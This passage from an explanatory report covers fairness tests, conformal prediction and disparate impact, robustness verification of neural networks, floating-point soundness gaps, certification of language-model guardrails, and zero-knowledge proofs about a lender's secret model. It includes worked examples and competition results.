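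The theorems may also not apply to predictions of amounts, such as how much of a loan a borrower will repay. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives conditions under which the conflict does and does not carry over to such predictions. For yes-or-no decisions, though, the lender still has to choose which inequality to limit most strictly, and cannot derive that choice from a proof. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

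### Small and overlapping groups

Fairness limits often require more data than a limit on the overall error rate, because they concern only people with a particular outcome within a particular group. About 40 of the lender's 1,000 randomly approved applicants default. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, about four of those defaulters are from group B. Even if the model predicted all four correctly, the exact binomial bound would only show, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 53% of group B's defaulters. To observe 300 defaulters from group B, the lender would have to approve 7,500 of its members at random, which would take seven and a half years of applications from that group.

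Testing a few large groups does not protect the smaller groups inside them. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants who are young men, young women, older men and older women. It refuses all the young women and older men, and approves everyone else. It has refused half of each sex and half of each age group, so it satisfies demographic parity by sex and by age.

Testing combinations of characteristics as well is the obvious remedy, but the number of groups grows quickly. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are about 59,000 possible groups. Dividing the failure probability among that many is still practical, but many of the groups are tiny. The ten characteristics divide people into 1,024 types, and 10,000 applicants a year would provide an average of only about ten of each.

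### When fair predictions lead to unequal decisions

A fairness guarantee that holds for a model may not hold for the people who use it. Researchers have studied this problem most directly in conformal prediction, where a common fairness standard is equalised coverage, meaning the same coverage in every group. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes equalised coverage as a pragmatic compromise, because full conditional coverage cannot be achieved.

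Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equalised coverage makes people's decisions fairer. They recruited 600 people online and gave each person one of three tasks: identifying someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, identifying an occupation from a short biography, or identifying an emotion from a voice recording. Each person answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones. Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions:

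- no help;
- ordinary conformal sets, with 90% coverage overall;
- conformal sets with 90% coverage in each group;
- sets designed to have a chosen average size, without a conformal guarantee.

For each group of people in the photographs, biographies or recordings, the researchers calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. They then divided the largest figure by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means every group benefited equally. The arrows in the table show the change from ordinary sets to sets with equalised coverage.

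| Task and groups | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size (answers) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age groups | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, women and men | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices, women and men | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Equalising coverage worked as intended, but it made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. In the photograph task, it raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for the youngest group and lowered them by 9% for the oldest, although the decrease was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the larger, less helpful sets needed to reach 90% coverage for difficult groups.

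The evidence is good but not conclusive. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results of all three tasks agreed. However, three results would all go the predicted way by chance one time in eight. The researchers present the ratio as a descriptive statistic, and several of the effects on individual groups were not significant. The participants were paid volunteers, not doctors or loan officers.

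The researchers' advice to equalise set sizes instead has weaker support. On the biographies, sets designed for a chosen average size differed by only 0.01 answers on average between women and men, but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, slightly worse than with equalised coverage. Something other than average size must have affected the benefits.

A follow-up, *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), replaced the human participants with language models. Equalised coverage again made benefits less equal in all three tasks, but by very different amounts than with people. On the voice recordings, the excess of the ratio over 1 rose from 0.11 to 0.79 with the language model, compared with 0.01 to 0.28 with people. Across five conformal methods and a fourth task, predicting income, smaller gaps in set size went with more equal benefits, and smaller gaps in coverage went with less equal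 ones. Such simulations can help researchers choose which methods to test on people, but they can't replace those tests. Researchers have not given up on equalised coverage. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) keeps explicit coverage requirements for each group and tries to reduce finer disparities within groups.

Some fairness properties of a model's output carry over to decisions, but only when the decisions are based on that output alone. Hardt and colleagues show that if a score satisfies equalised odds, so does any decision based only on the score. Dwork and colleagues prove a similar result for individual fairness. Neither result applies when the person making the decision also looks at a photograph or the applicant's file.

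Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers in each group, and an employee reviews every refusal. If the employee reverses half of the wrongful refusals in group A but only a fifth in group B, the final rates of wrongful refusal are 5% and 8%. The model's guarantee still holds, but the lender no longer treats good borrowers in the two groups equally. For a guarantee that covers its final decisions, the lender would have to run the fairness test on the model and the employee together. That requires a sample of applicants who go through the usual review but are all approved, whatever the verdict.

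## Robustness certificates for neural networks

The guarantees described so far are mostly about averages, so some cases can still go wrong. A robustness certificate covers every input in a stated set and needs no assumption about which inputs are common. Such certificates matter because neural networks can fail in a way that averages hide. An attacker can often change a network's correct classification of a photograph by altering the pixels by amounts too small to see.

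A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if every input within ε of x gets the same answer as x. With images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single value. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue) that run from 0 to 255, so a distance of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by up to 8 levels, independently of the others. For a lender's network, local robustness at one application could mean that the decision would stay the same even if every amount in the application were wrong by up to 1%.

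Robustness is different from accuracy, since a network that labelled every image "cat" would be robust everywhere. A model that approves some people and refuses others cannot be robust everywhere, because nearly identical applications can fall on opposite sides of its cut-off. Cut-offs pose the same problem for individual fairness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines global robustness through a network's scores rather than its decisions, requiring that the scores of any two inputs within a distance δ of each other differ by at most ε. Checking this means analysing two copies of the network at once, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks.

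### Rules for avoiding collisions

Verifiers can also check a global property, which is a rule about a whole region of inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one example. Katz and colleagues did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had replaced an earlier design's advice table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

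Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if those encounters had been drawn at random and none had failed, they would only have supported an upper limit of about two failures in a million. One rule that Katz and colleagues checked covers encounters in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. A network should never advise "clear of conflict" in these encounters. They proved that all 42 networks the rule applied to never give that advice in any such encounter, of which there are infinitely many.

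Another rule required the network to repeat its last advice or give the all-clear if the aircraft were far apart in height and that advice was a weak left turn. The verifier found an input where the network did neither, confirming a fault that engineers had seen in simulations. A third rule, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, failed for 35 of 36 networks. The engineers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the rule needed correcting.

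### How a verifier proves a property

A hidden unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. A tiny network with two such units might compute

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that f is never negative. Testing a thousand values of x would leave the values between them unchecked. Interval arithmetic covers every value by tracking the lowest and highest number that each part of the network can produce. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, the first unit's output does too, and the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2 for f, so the method cannot rule out a negative value.

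In fact f never leaves [0, 1]. Getting −1 would require x to be −1 in the first unit and 1 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not keep track of the fact that both units receive the same x. Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem:

- For x from −1 to 0, the first unit's output is between 0 and 1 and the second's is 0, so f is in [0, 1].
- For x from 0 to 1, the first unit's output is between 1 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so f is in [0, 2].

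Neither half allows a negative value, which completes the proof. The calculated ranges may be too wide, but they always contain the true ones. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a property that holds for such an over-approximation must also hold for the network. Interval arithmetic is therefore a sound verifier, meaning it never proves a false property. A property it fails to prove may still be true.

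Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. For x from −1 to 1, x + 1 is never negative, so the first unit outputs x + 1. The second unit's output never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. So f(x) is at least x + 1 − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative, and this proof needs no split. Many leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound, in which they carry straight-line bounds like this one through every layer and split only when the result is too loose.

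### Why some proofs take too long

Splitting on a unit creates two cases, one in which the unit is active and one in which it outputs 0. Each further unit can double the number of cases, so n units can lead to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Most proofs need far fewer, because a unit that stays active, or stays at 0, throughout the region needs no split, and splitting on one unit often determines whether others are active. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled the rest. Even so, their program took about 110 hours to prove one rule for 41 of the aircraft networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

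They also argued that no method is likely to be fast on every network, because deciding whether some input breaks a rule is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for any such problem would give a fast method for all of them. The argument turns a logical puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether someone can choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can evaluate this clause:

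1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results for all n clauses, so it can output n only if the puzzle has a solution.

The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. The construction Katz and colleagues published for this also allows 0.5, but the theorem still holds because one can instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, to equal 0. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is already NP-complete for networks with one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), added a bound missing from the original argument.

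A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to save time. They remain sound but return "unknown" on hard cases.

### Randomised smoothing

Another method treats the network as a black box. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard form in 2019. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise added to each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the most frequent answer has probability p, it cannot change for any image within the radius

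R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the inverse normal function. It gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 50% and 2.33 for p = 99%.

The proof is based on the worst possible network. Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and some copies cross into a region where the network answers differently. The original answer's share of the copies falls fastest if the border of that region is a flat plane and the image moves straight towards it. Since a share p of the copies starts on the near side, the plane is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The share falls to 50% only when the centre reaches the plane, so in any network with the same p, the original answer keeps its majority until the image has moved at least that far.

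The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 1.16/√150,528 = 0.003, or about three-quarters of one grey level. A change of the same length concentrated on one pixel is too small to turn it from black to white, which takes √3, or 1.73. Yet the network must recognise the object through noise with a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels to receive this certificate.

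Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample, and the certificate has a failure probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a typical set-up that runs the network 2,000 times per image, using 50 runs to choose the answer and 1,950 to bound p. Even if all 1,950 give that answer, the exact binomial lower bound on p at 95% confidence is only 99.85%, which limits the radius to 1.48 when σ is 0.5. Fifty times as many runs would raise that maximum only to about 2.

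The paper proposes a certificate that requires less computation because it takes a single run. In exchange, it guarantees only that certification fails for at most a small chosen share of images. Like marginal coverage in conformal prediction, this guarantee is an average, so the failures could all occur on one kind of image.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the tool α,β-CROWN finished ahead of six others. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it won again,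 against twelve others, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track.

That percentage is a poor summary of the field. Almost a third of the problems involve networks with only about 4,000 weights. Finding a counterexample to robustness also counts as solving a problem, and 1,182 of the winner's solutions were counterexamples. On the other hand, the designers of several problem sets removed the cases that simple methods could prove. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 sets.

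| Networks | Weights | Values that may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
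| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress on the aircraft networks has been rapid. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including rules that Katz and colleagues' program could not solve. Four tools also solved all 100 problems built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. These results show that an NP-complete problem can still be manageable at the sizes people need.

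The competition's two transformers are harder to verify, even though they have only two or three layers. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes straight-line bounds looser. The two networks classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. Each value in an image could change by at most one level, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases within 100 seconds per image.

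VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights, yet the winner proved every property. The difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how many units could switch between active and 0. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel may change. It affects just nine positions in the first layer, so a verifier can calculate every other value there exactly. The effect spreads in later layers, but most units stay far from their switching point. Other VGG16 problems allow all 150,528 values to change. The competition report does not give the size of those changes, but they must presumably be very small for the proofs to succeed. These results therefore do not show that a verifier could certify VGG16 against changes of 8 levels.

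### The cost of being certifiable

Another set in the competition comes from image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One of them, for the CIFAR-10 photographs, has an ordinary accuracy of 57.19%. Its certified accuracy at a distance of 8/255 is 35.49%, which is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved local robustness. For another 1.34% of images, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit. The network classifies about 20% of images correctly but gives a different answer after some change of at most 8 levels.

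Making a network certifiable lowers its ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network in Bazinet and colleagues' comparison of error bounds classified 94% of images correctly, whereas a certifiable network achieved 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy at the smaller distance of 2/255. The two networks also differed in design, which may explain part of the gap.

Verification can also be slow. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of 60,000 verification attempts reached the 1,000-second limit, and for one network 14% did. The competition used 60 of these problems, deliberately including hard ones, and the winner solved 38.

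A local certificate covers only inputs close to one image, so it gives no guarantee about other images. The owner can run the verifier on each new image, if the decision can wait, or rely on a statistical guarantee instead. For example, proofs for 35.49% of 10,000 test images support the claim, with 99% confidence, that the network classifies at least 34% of new images from the same population both correctly and robustly. This claim assumes that the images are drawn independently, an assumption the individual proofs do not need.

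### When the verifier is wrong

Ladner and colleagues also counted incorrect verdicts, together with claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. A tool called Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one.

An invalid counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect because someone has to find a valid counterexample. The organisers therefore included problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Eight of NeuralSAT's errors and the winner's only error occurred on these problems.

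The results on small transformers show why such tests are necessary. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark designers had filtered out almost every image with a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. The competition therefore cannot show whether ACT's proofs are correct, and ACT made ten errors on other problems.

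Some entries sometimes report that a property holds without attempting a proof. SobolBox, for example, searches for the extremes of a network's outputs and may declare that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet they earn the same points as a proof. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore ask which verifier produced it and in which mode.

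Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. But an owner who has to answer for a system needs more than a verifier's good record. The organisers eventually want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check them. Owners would then no longer have to trust the verifier. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, although real hardware rounds numbers.

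### Language models

Of the systems in the competition, the sentence filters are the closest to language models. A language model converts a sentence into a list of numbers, which is reduced to 30, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier analyses only the small network and tries to show that its answer stays the same throughout a box containing the numbers for many rewordings of one sentence. The winner found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes, but a point inside a box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

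*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main verification methods so far apply only to small networks, and that most defences for language models have no provable guarantees. It predicts that proving individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates that GPT-2 small's choice of the next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change by up to 0.002. The method first certified 54% of 50 test inputs, using an estimated error multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. Searches then found false certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed every known false certificate and lowered the share of inputs certified to 40%. But the lack of further errors in tests is only statistical evidence that the method is sound, not a proof. The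 certificates also rarely apply to changes in what users type, since replacing one word would normally change the numbers by far more than 0.002.

Smoothing can protect against changes to whole words, provided the model only has to choose between a few labels. *CertMoE* (2026) uses a version that hides a random selection of tokens instead of adding noise. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each run keeps 10 and hides the rest, and 99% of runs give the same label. An attacker who replaces six tokens can affect only the runs that keep at least one of them, which is 48% of runs. At least 51% must still give the original label, so the majority cannot change. With seven replaced tokens, the guarantee fails. The model has to recognise the right label from a tenth of the text, which may be possible for the tone of a film review but not for a contract with one decisive clause. The certificate also does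 not cover added or deleted words.

Replacing words with synonyms is a more natural kind of change. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) used interval arithmetic on several types of sequence model, trained to suit the method, and certified between 38.5% and 59% of documents against such replacements.

Other work offers guarantees that hold for most changes to an input rather than all of them. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) puts an upper limit on how often a model fails when a prompt varies in ordinary ways, without an attacker. It could certify unmodified models only to a limited extent, but it could certify more models after adjusting them to reduce the effect of such variations. This kind of guarantee seems well suited to users who make typing errors, but an attacker would look for the remaining changes that make the model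 fail.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studies guardrails, which are classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. It represents harmful prompts as a probability distribution over a model's internal numbers and calculates how much of that distribution the guardrail is certain to flag. The guaranteed share was 90% for a guardrail based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. A more cautious threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%. A guardrail that flagged every prompt would also reach 100%, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms. The figure's usefulness also depends on how well the distribution describes the harmful prompts people write.

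None of these certificates shows that a chatbot's answer to an open-ended question is safe or true. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model produces a rare unsafe output, but it does not cover changes to the input.

### Small pixel changes and real disturbances

Certificates for images usually allow every pixel to change independently by a few intensity levels. Someone who edits an image file can make such changes, so the certificates are relevant to deliberate attacks. But when a camera moves or a shadow falls across a road sign, many pixels change together, some by a hundred levels or more. Most disturbances that occur in practice therefore fall outside the certificate, which mostly covers images that will never occur.

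In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The winner proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. The movements have to be so small partly because the designers record the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and allow every combination of values within those ranges. A larger movement would widen the ranges until they included images that no camera could produce.

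A second network can also generate the disturbance. In a set of problems about handwritten digits, a generator turns a few input numbers into slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier analyses the generator and the classifier together. Six tools solved all 72 problems. These certificates cover a change people would recognise, but only in the forms the generator can produce.

Robustness certificates are most convincing when the inputs are a few measured quantities with known errors. In ACAS Xu, every point in the region that a rule describes consists of a distance, a direction and a pair of speeds, so a proof about the region covers encounters that could happen. The lender's inputs are similar. If an applicant's income is known only to within 2%, a verifier could check whether any figure in that range would reverse a refusal. If one would, the lender could send the file to an employee.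 The check would not help an applicant whose file wrongly includes a stranger's default, because correcting that mistake changes the file by much more than 2%.

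## Whether the proof covers the system in use

The third premise in the argument from a guarantee to trust was that the proof is about the system in use. A verifier analyses a network as a mathematical function, but applicants deal with a computer program that approximates that function, and with the software around it. The premise can fail because the program rounds numbers or because the lender has changed something since the proof. If the lender keeps its model secret, outsiders may also be unable to tell which model made a decision.

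### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Double precision allows 53 significant digits. The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it, normally to 2⁵³. A program that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gets 0. If it subtracts first, calculating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. In single precision, which many networks use, the same error occurs at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

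Each layer of a network adds up many products, and a graphics processor splits these sums among units that work in parallel. The order of addition can differ between machines, and even between runs on the same machine, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. Suppose a verifier applies interval arithmetic to the sum above and subtracts first. It gets exactly 1, so it can prove that the result is at least 0.5. This is true in exact arithmetic, but a deployed program that adds first will output 0. Some researchers call this difference between exact and deployed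 arithmetic the implementation gap. Giving the verifier more digits does not close the gap, because the deployed program still rounds.

Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested gave wrong bounds for networks deliberately built to behave differently once deployed. They argue that computing bounds that hold for the deployed network takes much more computation, partly because the verifier has to allow for every order in which the program might add numbers. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number of small units, might help because its rounding errors have a known limit.

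Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. Lipschitz-based certification calculates an upper limit on how fast the gap between a network's highest score and any other score can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is 5 and shrinks by at most 10 per unit of distance, the answer cannot change within a distance of 0.5. Murray tested an existing certifier that makes no rounding errors itself. For three ordinary image networks, a search found false certificates at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances normally certified for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a second search found none among the test images. But when someone had chosen the weights to exploit rounding, at least 0.25% to 7.9% of the certificates at those distances were false, depending on the data set. Rounding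 therefore seems a minor risk for an owner who trained the network honestly, but a serious one for a regulator relying on somebody else's network.

Murray's own certifier also calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the certified distance. If rounding can change the gap by at most 0.01, a gap of 5 certifies a distance of 0.499 instead of 0.5. The certifier rejected every certificate known to be false and took milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10 photographs, where measurements at higher precision recovered most of the loss. The proof assumes the hardware rounds the result of every operation to the nearest number it can store, and covers only fairly simple networks.

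The lender's 5% limit on its error rate avoids the problem if the lender tests the deployed program, because the test then counts any mistakes that rounding causes.

### Changes to the model and the software around it

Compressing a system to save memory, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, voids its certificate just as retraining does. The owner then has to run the verifier again or, if the certificate limits an error rate, add the rate at which the old and new versions disagree to the old limit.

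Software also prepares the inputs before they reach the model. Suppose the lender has a monotone model, so that a higher income never lowers the score, but the program that prepares applications treats any income above $1 million as a typing error and replaces it with the average. A rise from $900,000 to $1.1 million could then lower an applicant's score, even though the proof about the model is correct. Similarly, if a program doubles the contrast of a photograph, a change of 4 levels in the original becomes a change of 8, so a certificate for changes of up to 8 levels in the processed image covers changes of only up to 4 levels in the original.

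The final step is the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. A lender might test its approval rates for fairness with a cut-off of 30% predicted risk, then later lower the cut-off to 25%. The model's weights have not changed, but the approval rates have, and the difference between groups may no longer be within the fairness limit.

A verifier needs a formal description of each step between the application and the decision, so owners who rely on a verifier tend to have proofs that cover only the network. A statistical test can treat all of those steps as one black box.

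### Proofs that a small program can check

Verifiers are complicated programs, and several made errors in the 2026 competition. Szász and colleagues note that some verifiers rely on general-purpose solvers whose shortcuts can break soundness. An owner can have the verifier write out its proof and use a much simpler program to check each step, so that the owner doesn't have to trust the verifier.

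For example, splitting the range at 0 shows that the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is never negative for x from −1 to 1. A verifier could write out that proof as two cases:

- For x from −1 to 0, the network computes x + 1. A negative output would require x + 1 < 0, while the range requires −x ≤ 1. Adding these gives 1 < 1, which is impossible.
- For x from 0 to 1, the network computes (x + 1) − x = 1, which is not negative.

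The checker has to confirm that the cases cover the whole range, that the formula in each case is right and that the inequalities add up as stated. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases. For a large network, finding a useful set of cases can take days, but checking them is ordinary arithmetic that a short program can do with exact fractions. In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. A bug in the verifier then leads to a rejected proof instead of a false certificate. The drawback is the size of the proof, which needs an entry for every case.

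A computer can also check the theory behind a verifier. Murray did this with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the proofs, and Murray audited the definitions, the assumptions and the main theorems. This division of labour is reasonable, since Rocq checks the steps no matter who wrote them. However, separate Python code issues the certificates, and it has no proof of its own, so users have to trust that it follows the theory.

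Checking the proof does not close the implementation gap either. The certifier in which Murray found false certificates had been formally verified. Its theorem was correct but covered only networks that compute in exact arithmetic.

### Checking claims about a secret model

A regulator can run these checks only with access to the weights. The lender may refuse to share them, because competitors could copy the model and applicants could learn to game it. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a choice between revealing too much and proving nothing. Two cryptographic tools, used together, avoid this choice.

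To make a commitment, the lender combines its weights with a random number, runs them through a scrambling function and publishes the short result. In practice, nobody can work out the weights from this result, and the lender cannot later produce different weights that match it.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that their income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without disclosing it.

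A standard illustration uses a map. The prover claims to have coloured it with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round:

1. The prover swaps the colours at random, for example turning everything red into blue and everything blue into red, and covers every country.
2. The verifier picks one border.
3. The prover uncovers the two countries on either side of it.

If the colouring is valid, the verifier sees two different random colours and learns nothing about the rest of the map. If the colouring is invalid, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking such a border in each round. After 1,000 rounds, a cheating prover has at most a 0.99^1,000 chance of escaping detection, or about 1 in 23,000. Colouring a map with three colours is NP-complete, so one can translate any statement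 with checkable evidence into a map. Modern systems use additions and multiplications of whole numbers instead of maps, and many need only a single message from the prover.

The lender can use both tools to show which model it is using. It publishes a commitment to its model and proves to the regulator that the committed model has a certain property. With each decision, it sends the applicant a proof that the committed model gives this result for their application. Without the proof for each decision, a company could certify one model and use another. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for an insurer. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract, proposes using these tools to build logs from which the public can check that all decisions followed the same policy.

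A proof that a lender applied one committed model to everybody doesn't show that the model makes good decisions. The lender could produce this proof even if its model refused the same 200 creditworthy cash earners every year. But applicants can only check a proof about their application if they know what data the application contains, so the lender would have to show them the credit file it used. An applicant whose file wrongly included a stranger's default could then find the mistake, even though the proof was valid.

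These systems compute with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, so they also avoid the differences that floating-point addition causes. The lender would have to prove the model's properties for this whole-number version too. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research covers the step from input to prediction and much less covers data preparation. A valid proof may therefore start from inputs that faulty software has already altered.

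### What FairZK proves

Proving individual predictions is practical for small models. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports proving a small network's predictions for 45,222 people in 40 seconds on a laptop. It also reports that an earlier system needs 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights.

Their own system, FairZK, produces a proof about the fairness of a secret model as a whole. It took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. They estimate that an earlier method, which checks fairness by proving thousands of predictions, would need 115 days for a network of similar size. FairZK is fast because it does not prove any predictions. It calculates a fairness score from the committed weights and some public statistics about the two groups. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability,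 the formula is

score = ¼ × |sum of wᵢ × gᵢ| + ½ × (sum of |wᵢ| × rᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of input i, gᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that input, and rᵢ is the furthest that anyone's value lies from their own group's average. The score is an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average predictions.

Suppose a model has two inputs with weights 4 and −2. The groups' averages differ by 0.1 for the first input and 0.05 for the second, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average. The first part of the score is 0.075, but the second is 1.5, for a total of 1.575. Two average probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a limit of 1.575 rules nothing out.

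The same was true of all 18 models for which Zhang and colleagues compared the score with the measured gap. The lowest score was 1.17, for a model with a gap of 4.8 percentage points, and the highest was about 2,022, for one with a gap of 8.7 points. FairZK proves that the owner calculated the score correctly from the committed weights, which does not establish that the model is fair.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose and suggest using the score to compare models of the same design. Fairer models got lower scores in their tests, but the researchers tested only three models for each design and data set. In one comparison, the gap fell from 9.5 points to 0.7, while the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8.

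Even a much tighter score would cover only average predictions, not the decisions based on them. If a model predicts a 31% risk for everyone in group A and 29% for everyone in group B, the averages differ by only 2 percentage points, but a lender with a cut-off of 30% would refuse all of group A and approve all of group B.

### Audit data that the provider has not seen

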